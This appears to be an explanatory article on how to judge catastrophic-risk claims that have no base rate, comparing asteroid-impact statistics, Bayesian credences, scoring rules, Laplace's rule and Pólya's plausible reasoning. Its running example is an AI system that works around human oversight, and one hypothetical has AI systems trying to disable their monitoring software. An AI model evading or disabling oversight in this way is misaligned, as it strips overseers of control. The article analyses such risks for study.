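# Plausibility rankings and numerical probabilities for speculative claims of catastrophic risk

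## Catastrophic-risk claims that have no base rate

A catastrophic-risk claim is a claim that some event could kill a large share of humanity or do lasting damage to its future. Some of these events, such as large asteroid impacts, have happened before, and scientists can estimate how often. Others, such as a permanent loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI), have never happened. People who study risk disagree about how to handle claims about events that have never happened. Some give a numerical probability, some only rank the claim against others or report how much evidence bears on it, and some refuse to give any number.

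Asteroid impacts are the well-documented case. Earth has more than 170 established impact craters, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and water and moving tectonic plates have destroyed many others. The Moon's craters are far better preserved, and scientists have combined images of them with the ages of lunar rocks to trace how the impact rate fell over the history of the solar system. About 65 million years ago, an object some 10 kilometres across formed the Chicxulub crater near the Yucatán Peninsula and very likely killed off the dinosaurs.

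Telescope surveys provide a separate estimate of the same rate. They miss many asteroids, so astronomers model which ones a given telescope would fail to see and correct the count. After that correction, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), by Nesvorný and colleagues, estimates that there are about 830 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide and that one hits Earth about every 640,000 years. The same paper converts its impact rate into an expected number of lunar craters, which falls roughly between two published counts. The match is loose because the large craters lie mostly on old terrain that a different population of objects may have struck. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) estimates that astronomers have already found about 88% of near-Earth asteroids around a kilometre wide or larger.

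*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often Earth is hit by objects wider than 140 metres, which can devastate a region. The study simulated 5 million orbits over 150 years, and three of the simulated objects hit Earth. Scaled to the estimated 22,800 real objects of this size, that rate is about 0.00009 impacts a year, or one every 11,000 years. One more hit would have raised the yearly figure to 0.00012, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.00006. *NEOMOD 3* estimates one such impact about every 20,000 years.

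These numbers are also rough. The yearly estimates that Nugent and colleagues collect, going back to 1941, run from 0.00001 to 0.0005, a fiftyfold spread. But most of them lie within a factor of ten of one another, even though astronomers used quite different methods and the number of known asteroids kept growing. The team infers from this agreement that the undiscovered asteroids are "known unknowns", on orbits much like those of the known ones, except for objects from outside the solar system, of which astronomers had seen only two. The estimates cover only the frequency of impacts. There is little data on the global effects of a large impact, so nobody can properly check the models of how many people it would kill.

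The running example of a claim with no base rate is that people will permanently lose control of AI systems by 2100 (the loss-of-control claim). *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, names loss of control over a system with superhuman planning ability as the most discussed AI scenario and the one most directly linked to human extinction. In that scenario, the system's goals do not fully match human ones, it works around human oversight, and people die out because nothing in its goals protects them.

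Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events to draw on and no agreed way to extrapolate from small events to large ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why that matters by comparing AI with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate the rate of impacts larger than any they have observed. With AI, the unknowns concern technical progress and governance, and it is unclear how to put those into a comparable model.

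*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that, for the most advanced AI, analysts cannot even list all the relevant events, so they have no fixed set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Astronomers have this problem to a small degree with interstellar objects, but the paper treats it as the central problem for AI.

### Probability, base rates and evidence

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A claim that AI will cause one differs from the loss-of-control claim, though the two often appear together. People could in principle lose control permanently and still live well, and AI could cause an existential catastrophe while still under human control, for instance through a war fought with AI weapons.

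Probability here means credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects a claim to be true. Credences must follow the rules of probability, so someone who gives a claim 0.2 must give its denial 0.8. A long-run frequency instead measures how often something happens. If large impacts happen once in 640,000 years, a person can use that frequency as their credence that one will happen next year.

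A credence, or degree of belief, is easy to confuse with a measured likelihood when no count of past cases exists. P(doom), the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is always a credence. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50. The strategist was reporting a credence, though viewers would naturally take it for a measured likelihood.

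A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a relevant set of past cases, called the reference class. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a car insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash from past accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. Choosing the class always takes judgement. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, suggested treating a Greek exit as a case of failed negotiation, of withdrawal from an international agreement, or of forced currency conversion, each of which would give its own base rate. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. They disagree about whether any of these is similar enough to be useful.

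A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio measures the force of that evidence: how probable it is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

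$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that in a garage's records, one in five used cars of a certain model has a failing gearbox. A buyer's prior is then 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The car whines on the test drive. In the same records, 60% of cars with a failing gearbox whine, as do 15% of cars with a working one, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying 1/4 by 4 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the buyer should put the probability of a failing gearbox at 0.5.

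Every number in that calculation came from the garage's files. For the loss-of-control claim, there are no such files from which to get a prior, and the likelihood ratio for any piece of evidence is itself someone's estimate. Bayes' theorem still holds, because it only constrains how the numbers relate to each other.

### Order and size

Without records, estimates can end up very far apart. At the start of a study published in 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recorded a median probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 of about 0.001 in a sceptical group and 0.25 in a concerned one. That is a 250-fold difference. (They counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so the figures are not estimates of the loss-of-control claim.)

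Shared evidence alone would not make such estimates converge. If both groups saw a new finding and agreed that its likelihood ratio was 4, as in the example of the whining car, Bayes' theorem would raise the sceptics' probability from 0.001 to about 0.004 and the concerned group's from 0.25 to about 0.57.

People who disagree this much about the numbers may still rank the claims in the same order. Someone packing for a flight can lift three suitcases and rank them from heaviest to lightest, but needs a scale to find out how much heavier one is than the next, or whether any of them is over the airline's limit.

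At one impact in 640,000 years, the chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits Earth between now and 2100 is about 0.0001, and lower still if one excludes the large asteroids that astronomers have already found and ruled out as threats. The sceptics' figure for an AI catastrophe is more than eight times that, and the concerned group's is about two thousand times. Both figures therefore rank an AI catastrophe as more likely than a large impact, so a reader who saw only that ranking could not tell the groups apart.

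A plausibility ranking orders hypotheses from more to less plausible without giving the size of the differences between them. Numerical probabilities include that information, since 0.25 is 250 times 0.001, and readers can compare each one with a threshold. The extra information is useful only if there is some reason to trust it, and the positions below differ on when there is.

### Four uses of "plausible"

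People on different sides use the word "plausible" to mean different things. Fox (1985), who worked on decision-making software at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund Laboratories in London, made an early attempt to distinguish it from "possible" and "probable". He called a proposition possible if it is not known to violate any necessary condition, and probable if it is possible and at least one item of evidence favours it. He called it plausible if it is possible and there is an argument for it, or the arguments for it are stronger than those against it. His example was the idea that some subatomic particles remain undiscovered, which a mathematical argument could make plausible before any observation. On his account, a claim can be plausible even when there is evidence against it.

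Four uses matter for claims of catastrophic risk.

The mathematician George Pólya studied how people come to trust an unproved conjecture. The conjecture gains what he called credibility when one of its consequences turns out to be true, and loses some when a consequence looks doubtful. Pólya did not require a number for how much the credibility changes.

The philosopher Carlo Cellucci calls a hypothesis plausible when the arguments for it outweigh the arguments against it, given what people know at the time. Fox's definition is similar. Neither definition requires a number, but Fox noted that ranking hypotheses by plausibility requires a way to order the arguments, and suggested rules such as preferring short arguments to long ones.

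In Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning about evidence, Plausibility is the number left after subtracting the strength of the evidence against a claim from 1. It is paired with Belief, the strength of the evidence for the claim. Lohn explains the pair with a die that has a star on one visible face, two blank visible faces and three hidden faces. Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6.

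A reviewer may grade a claim "weakly plausible" to describe how good the evidence is and which way it points, without estimating how likely the claim is to be true.

| What someone may mean by "plausible" | The word from here on |
|---|---|
| The standing of a conjecture, which evidence raises or lowers (Pólya) | credibility |
| The arguments for outweigh the arguments against (Cellucci) | plausible, in lower case |
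| What is left after subtracting the evidence against (Dempster-Shafer theory) | Plausibility, with a capital |
| A label for the quality and direction of the evidence | evidence grade |

A claim can be plausible in one of these senses and not in another, so two people could disagree about whether it is plausible and both be right. A claim that somebody has just made up and nobody has examined has a Plausibility of 1, the maximum, because no evidence counts against it, but its Belief is 0. It is not plausible in Cellucci's sense, since it has no arguments on its side. Its credibility has not changed, and a reviewer would have nothing to grade.

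### The positions and where they part

Bayesians hold that every claim should get a probability, however thin the evidence, and that this probability should be updated by Bayes' theorem as new evidence arrives. Followers of Pólya hold that evidence usually shows whether a claim has become more or less credible, but seldom by how much. In Cellucci's analytic method, an inquirer proposes a hypothesis, weighs the arguments for and against it, and keeps it as long as the arguments for it are stronger. Those who would withhold numbers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, hold that governments should not base policy on probabilities produced without a sound method. Others want analysts to report separately how much evidence supports a claim, how much counts against it and how much is unknown. Lohn proposes doing this with Belief and Plausibility, while others use evidence grades.

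They differ on three points. The first is how to judge an argument with many steps. The case for the loss-of-control claim, for example, has several steps: people build systems with the required ability, those systems have goals their makers did not want, and attempts to correct them fail. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates, which is called decomposition, or judge the argument as a whole. The two methods may give very different answers.

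A plausibility ranking may be enough to decide which of two risks to study first. It is less clear whether a ranking is enough to decide how much money to spend on either, or whether to delay a technology that would also do good.

Researchers have scored forecasters on elections, wars and other events whose outcomes are known within months or a few years. The parties' last disagreement is about whether those scores are evidence of skill at forecasting an event that has never happened and may be most of a century away.

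## The case for giving every claim a numerical probability

*Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky's essay on making real decisions with probabilities, argues that a person can put a number on a claim without data, by asking what they would stake on it. Many people hold the opposite view, that nobody should call an event 20% likely without records showing that such events happen about a fifth of the time, or a tested model that yields the same figure.

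Karnofsky's test uses an imaginary ticket that pays $100 if the claim comes true and nothing otherwise. The most a person would pay for the ticket and the least they would sell it for, each divided by 100, are the low and high ends of their credence. Karnofsky tried the test on the claim that fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. He would not have paid $80 for the ticket or sold it for $20, so he put his credence between 0.2 and 0.8. He thought 0.5 was a tolerable starting point that research could improve.

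This test is hard to apply to the loss-of-control claim. The ticket might not pay out until 2100, in a world where people no longer control their machines and money may be worthless, so someone who thinks the claim likely might still offer very little for it. The price reflects a person's credence only if they imagine that somebody who already knows the answer will pay out at once.

Karnofsky favors numbers largely because they make disagreements easier to follow. "This bill is bad for America" could mean many things. If the speaker means that the bill will bring a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years, other people can give that claim their own probabilities and check later who was closer. Any remaining disagreement is about values. Two people who argue over whether AI is "an existential threat" might find that they give the loss-of-control claim probabilities of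 0.02 and 0.03, and that they mainly disagree about how much to spend on reducing the risk.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Bayesians also use Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee one side a loss, to argue that credences must obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in the 1920s. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and identified a person's credence with the price at which they would take either side of a bet.

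Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that X will happen and also 0.6 that it will not. They will pay 60 for a bet that returns 100 if X happens, and 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells them both bets, they pay 120 and get back 100, because exactly one bet pays out. They lose 20 whether or not X happens. If both credences are 0.4 instead, the bookmaker can buy both bets from them for 80. They then have to pay out 100, and again lose 20. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit in one of these two ways unless the credences add up to 1.

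If a person's betting prices break any of the other rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices likewise guarantees that person a loss. In 1955, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Lehman separately proved the converse, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of such bets can guarantee a loss. Without the converse, the argument would have little force, because people who obeyed the rules might be just as exposed to a guaranteed loss.

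An obvious objection is that the person can refuse the bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of each bet and give the same person a sure gain, which he calls a "Czech book". A person may also sensibly accept either of two bets but refuse to take both. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus can afford to lose one $2 bet but not two.

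Defenders reply that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency. Together the two bets are certain to pay 100, but the person in the example values them at 120. Ramsey himself objected that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were worded, which is a fault even if no bookmaker exists. The encyclopedia concludes that the argument does expose a defect in how a person values options, provided that their credences guide those values in the standard way, but that such a defect may not always be irrational. For example, someone who has no idea whether a difficult mathematical statement is a logical truth may reasonably give it a probability of 0.5, although the rules of probability require 1 if it is a logical truth.

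Even if the Dutch book argument is sound, it doesn't show which camp is right about AI risk. Someone who gives the loss-of-control claim 0.001 and its denial 0.999 is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone who gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The argument also doesn't require anyone to have a single number. Suppose one bet pays 100 if the claim is true and another pays 100 if it is false. A cautious person might pay at most 20 for either bet and sell either for no less than 80. They would pay at most 40 for the pair, which is certain to pay 100, and sell the pair for no less than 160, so nobody can trap them into a sure loss. Bayesians need a further premise to get from "credences must obey the rules" to "every claim should have a credence", usually that every decision implies a number whether or not anyone states it.

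### Scoring a forecast

Bets are one way to hold people to their numbers, and scores are another. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from gaming the systems that rated them. Under some of those systems, a forecaster could do better by announcing something other than what they expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for forecasts stated as probabilities:

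$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

Here n is the number of occasions, r is the number of possible outcomes, f is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome, and E is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between f and E on each occasion, averaged over all occasions. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for the worst possible one.

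Brier scored ten real forecasts of rain and got 0.19, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Saying "no rain" with full confidence every time would have scored 0.6, despite being right on seven occasions.

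The score also gives a second argument for the rules of probability, which doesn't rely on bets. The person with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in its denial would score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether X is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way. The person could therefore have known, without learning anything about X, that other credences were closer to the truth.

That example is one case of a general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out. For a broad family of scores that includes Brier's, any credences that break the rules of probability do worse, whatever happens, than some credences that obey them. No credences that obey the rules ever suffer the same fate. Refusing to bet is no escape from this argument, though it does assume that a number can measure how good a set of beliefs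 is, and the philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Greg Wheeler question that. (Cox's theorem reaches the rules of probability by a third route, from conditions on how degrees of plausibility should combine.)

Scoring works less well for a single event that may be decades away. If people still control AI in 2100, someone who gave the loss-of-control claim a probability of 0.001 will score 0.000002, and someone who gave it 0.25 will score 0.125. The lower score is better, but an event with a probability of 0.25 fails to happen three times in four, so one outcome is weak evidence about who judged better. Bayesians therefore look to the forecasters' track records on other questions. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the Bayesian mindset but describes it as an early-stage idea with little evidence behind it as a practical tool.

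### Starting without a base rate

A Bayesian who has no record of past losses of control still needs a prior. One old method starts from the fact that the event has not happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumed that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally probable. The same reasoning applies to an event that has failed to happen in each of n years:

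$$P(\text{event next year})=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The 2 in the formula adds two imaginary years to the start of the record, one with the event and one without, so the estimate never reaches zero.

For the loss-of-control claim, one could apply Laplace's rule to the roughly 80 years since the first electronic computers, during which people have never permanently lost control of a machine. This gives a probability of 1/82, or about 1.2%, a year. One could instead apply the rule to the roughly 300,000 years of our species, during which humanity has never permanently lost control of its future to anything. This gives about 0.0003% a year. The first estimate is more than 3,600 times the second.

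Davidson (2021) faced the same problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which estimates how soon researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gave a probability of 1/66 that it would arrive in the next year and about 20% that it would arrive by 2036.

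Davidson thought that estimate too high, because Laplace's rule gives even odds of success in the first year of research. The length of a trial is also arbitrary. He observes in the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* that trials of a day, a year or 30 years lead to very different predictions about the early period. He kept Laplace's method of learning from failure but replaced the first-year chance of 1/2 with something between 1/1,000 and 1/100, after looking at how often other ambitious technologies had succeeded. A first-year chance of 1/300 gave a 4% probability of success by 2036.

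With a first-year chance of 1/X, the simplest version of Davidson's rule gives 1/(X + n) after n years without the event. Applied to the two records above, it gives these chances of a loss of control in the 74 years to 2100:

| Record without the event | First-year chance of 1/2 (Laplace) | First-year chance of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years of computers | 48% | 6.4% |
| 300,000 years of humans | 0.025% | 0.025% |

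The starting assumption changes the answer more than sevenfold on the short record, but makes no visible difference on the long one, because 300,000 uneventful years outweigh it.

Both rows follow correctly from their assumptions, and the gap between them shows that Laplace's rule cannot supply a neutral prior, because using it requires a judgment about which past cases are relevant. A critic could take this as proof that the method is worthless, since it returns whatever figure the user wants, but comparing the rows does show what the two sides have to argue about. Nobody in the Stone Age could have lost control of an AI system, so those years do not test how safe such systems are. They are relevant only to someone who sees AI as one more upheaval of the kind humanity has always survived. The 80-year record has a milder form of the same problem, because the computers of 1950 could not have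 escaped anyone's control either. Counting only the years with highly capable systems would leave very few trials, and the result would then depend almost entirely on the first-year chance.

A Bayesian can also combine several records. Davidson spread his confidence over several rules, some based on calendar years and others on research effort or computing power, and gave more weight to those that had been better at predicting the absence of AGI so far. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how close the systems of the time were to AGI, so these are priors, not up-to-date forecasts. For the loss-of-control claim, giving one-tenth of the weight to the Laplace figure for the computer record and the rest to the figure for human history yields about 5%. Giving the computer record one-hundredth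 of the weight yields about 0.5%. These weights are also judgements that cannot be derived from the records.

### One finding, two priors

Suppose an independent laboratory plans to test the leading AI systems for attempts to switch off the software that monitors them. A Bayesian judges that the tests have a 0.6 chance of catching such an attempt if the loss-of-control claim is true, and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 3.

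If the tests catch an attempt, the odds triple. For someone who began with the computer record and Laplace's rule, the prior was 0.48, or odds of about 0.91 to 1. The new odds are 2.74 to 1, a probability of 0.73. For someone who began with human history, the probability rises from 0.00025 to about 0.00074, still less than one in a thousand. The two remain far apart after the same finding, as would the sceptical and concerned groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study.

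Eight independent findings of this kind would multiply the odds by 6,561, putting the second person at 0.62 and the first above 0.999. People with very different priors can therefore end up on the same side of a question if there is enough evidence and they agree on how strong it is. But they may well disagree about that. Someone who thinks the laboratory's tests would provoke any capable system into tampering with its monitor will give a positive result the same probability, say 0.6, whether or not the claim is true. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, so the finding should not change their probability for the claim at all.

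Bayes' theorem also constrains what people may conclude from good news. The tests have a 0.4 chance of catching nothing if the claim is true and a 0.8 chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of one half. If the tests had caught nothing, the first person would have had to lower their probability from 0.48 to 0.31. Anyone who would raise their probability after a positive result has to lower it at least somewhat after a negative one.

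### When the argument itself may be wrong

The updates so far take the analyst's reasoning for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with expert reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the probability that a reader should want is

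$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the probability of catastrophe. The report's own figure adds almost nothing to this, so the total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's estimate. The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, because it too may be mistaken.

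A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis used the long history of similar cosmic-ray collisions in space to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this reasoning had a gap. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected the argument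 and still found the risk to be small, below one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine at CERN, which some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The main safety analysis gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the harmlessness of black holes made by cosmic rays would then show that the collider's were harmless too. If they lost their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues recommend this approach because several independent arguments are less likely to all be wrong than any one of them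 is.

The analysis gave no probability of disaster, so Ord and colleagues worked out how low it would have to be. The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths times their probability) for the experiment, the risk had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They could find no substantive argument that the chance was that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

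But the risk given a flaw has no base rate either. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. In the one-in-a-billion example, changing the risk given a flaw from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million lowers the total from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the reported risk. The 1 in 100 may also be what Karnofsky calls a "modesty probability", the 1% or 10% that people often give to something they think almost impossible because they do not know how to justify going lower. He warns that such numbers can lead people to spend great effort on a huge but baseless threat.

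Ord and colleagues address a similar worry about their own method, that it would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. They reply that, with no known way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply helps the method avoid an absurd conclusion, but it doesn't give a value for a case like the collider, where physicists had described a possible mechanism.

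For AI, the correction mostly affects people who give very low numbers. Suppose someone's argument implies a probability of 0.001 for the loss-of-control claim, but they think there is a one in ten chance that the argument is unsound, in which case they would say 0.1. Their overall credence should be about 0.011, eleven times the original figure. Someone with the same doubts whose argument implies 0.25 would come down only to 0.235. The same reasoning would lower an estimate close to 1.

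### The charge of false precision

Experts often dislike giving probabilities. Some feel that a number conveys more precision than their knowledge warrants, according to *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article on how experts advise decision-makers. That objection would clearly apply if someone reported the 5% above as 4.8%, since the figure came from giving one guess a weight of one in ten. Experts have nonetheless given such numbers, and the article includes their probabilities that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years.

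Bayesians reply that one can state a probability together with how far new evidence would move it. A person may give 0.5 to heads on a coin they have tossed thousands of times, and also 0.5 to a win by the first of two chess players they have never heard of. A few more tosses would barely change the first probability, but learning the players' ratings could move the second to 0.9 or 0.1. Describing both as "about even", or refusing to give a number, would hide this difference.

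Laplace's rule shows the same contrast. Another 80 years without a loss of control would halve the yearly probability estimated from the computer record, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but would barely change the one estimated from human history. Before the laboratory ran its tests, the person with a prior of 0.48 could have reported that the results would move their credence to either 0.73 or 0.31. Weighted by how likely each result was, those two figures must average 0.48, because someone who expects the evidence to raise their credence on balance should raise it now.

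A reader who has both the probability and the range over which new evidence could move it can see that 0.48 is provisional and that one round of tests could change it a great deal. To give that range, though, a forecaster has to say what evidence might turn up and how probable each result would be. This is manageable for a planned test with two possible results, but for everything that might affect AI between now and 2100, the forecaster would be guessing at the range as well as the probability.

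## Pólya's plausible reasoning: which way the evidence points

George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician who taught at Stanford, drew on his own research to describe how mathematicians judge the credibility of a conjecture before they can prove it. Andrew Wiles worked for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem before he had a proof, and he would hardly have done so without good reason to think the theorem true. In *Patterns of Plausible Inference*, the second volume of *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), Pólya tried to write down what such reasons have in common.

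### Six patterns

In deductive logic, if a conjecture A implies B and B is false, then A is false. If B turns out to be true, nothing about A follows deductively. Pólya thought every reasonable person would still conclude that A had become more credible, and he called this inference the fundamental inductive pattern.

Leonhard Euler, for example, conjectured that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The cube could have refuted the conjecture and did not, so the conjecture is a little more credible. (It does fail for some solids with a hole through them. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0, so mathematicians had to restrict the claim.)

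A verified consequence adds much more credibility to a theory if it would have been improbable without the theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus was straying from its expected orbit, and in the 1840s they used Newton's theory of gravitation to calculate where an unknown planet must be to cause this. Observers looked there and found Neptune. Without the theory, few people would have expected a planet in that small patch of sky.

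Verifying several consequences of a conjecture supports it more if the consequences are of different kinds. After Euler's conjecture has been checked for the cube, checking it for a hexagonal prism adds little support because the two solids are so similar. A dodecahedron, with 20 corners, 30 edges and 12 faces, adds more because a rule that held only for prisms would probably have failed there.

A conjecture loses credibility when someone refutes a claim that would have implied it. For example, if every letter in an archive is genuine, then so is the 1790 letter that a historian wants to quote. If an expert finds a forgery elsewhere in the archive, the historian should trust the 1790 letter less, though it may still be genuine.

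A conjecture gains credibility when someone refutes a rival that is incompatible with it. Suppose scholars disagree about which of several artists painted an unsigned portrait. If a test finds a pigment invented after one candidate's death, each of the others becomes more credible.

Analogy gives the weakest support. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) describes Pólya's pattern for analogy, in which if A is analogous to B and B becomes more credible, A becomes somewhat more credible. For example, the circle has the largest area of all flat shapes with the same perimeter. A mathematician who has just proved this has some reason to expect that the sphere has the largest volume of all solids with the same surface area.

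### The same patterns in probability

Pólya also showed that these patterns agree with the rules of probability. If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, so the probability that both are true is just the probability of A. Therefore

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

P(B) is never more than 1, so verifying B cannot make A less probable. Verifying B multiplies the probability of A by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if B had a probability of 0.9 beforehand, and by 10 if B had a probability of 0.1. If A started at 0.05, its probability would rise to about 0.056 in the first case and to 0.5 in the second.

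P(B) includes the chance that B is true because A is, so it helps to separate out the chance of B if A is false:

$$P(B)=P(A)+P(B\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

If A has a prior probability of 0.05, a P(B) of 0.9 means that B had about a 0.89 chance of being true even if A was false. A P(B) of 0.1 means that this chance was only about 0.05. Verifying B is therefore strong evidence for A only if B would have been surprising without A. Pólya titled one chapter "Chance, the Ever-Present Rival Conjecture".

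The short form of the fundamental pattern leaves this condition out. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives the example of trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam. If trains run every 15 minutes on Mondays, and they are doing so today, the pattern implies that today is more likely to be a Monday. But if they run every 15 minutes every day, the timetable is no evidence about the day. The formula gives the correct answer here, since P(B) is 1 and dividing by 1 leaves the probability of A unchanged. Pólya seems to have known about the exception. According to Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, he had a separate rule that a result nobody would doubt even if A were false gives A almost no support.

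The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a more serious objection, which *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (Corfield, 2001) illustrates with the example of wet grass. Rain makes grass wet, so wet grass should make recent rain more credible. But someone who can see that the sprinkler is running learns nothing about rain from the wet grass. Corfield adds an example from arithmetic. Every number divisible by 4 is even, but learning that a number is either 2 or 6 shows both that it is even and that it is not divisible by 4.

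In both examples the person knows more than B. The formula is still correct for someone who learns only B, but people seldom learn one fact in isolation. They have to ask how probable B was given everything else they know, including any other possible cause of B.

The other patterns have similar derivations. If A and B are incompatible and someone refutes B, the probability of A becomes P(A)/(1 − P(B)). If two candidates for the unsigned portrait had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, ruling out the more probable one raises the other from 0.3 to 0.6. If the historian gave the letter a 0.9 probability of being genuine and the whole archive 0.6, the forgery elsewhere lowers the letter's probability to 0.75. Analogy is harder to derive, because "analogous" has no exact meaning in probability theory. One way is to suppose that a general principle would imply both A and B. Verifying B then makes the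 principle more probable, and A with it, provided nothing else connects A and B.

### Why Pólya left out the numbers

Pólya derived the patterns from probability theory but did not put numbers on conjectures. Corfield lists the contrasts Pólya drew between deduction and plausible reasoning. A valid proof holds for everyone, whatever they know about the subject, and nothing learned later can undo it. In plausible reasoning, everyone should agree on whether a piece of evidence makes a conjecture more or less plausible. The size of the change may differ from person to person, depends on knowledge of the field, and is open to revision when new information arrives.

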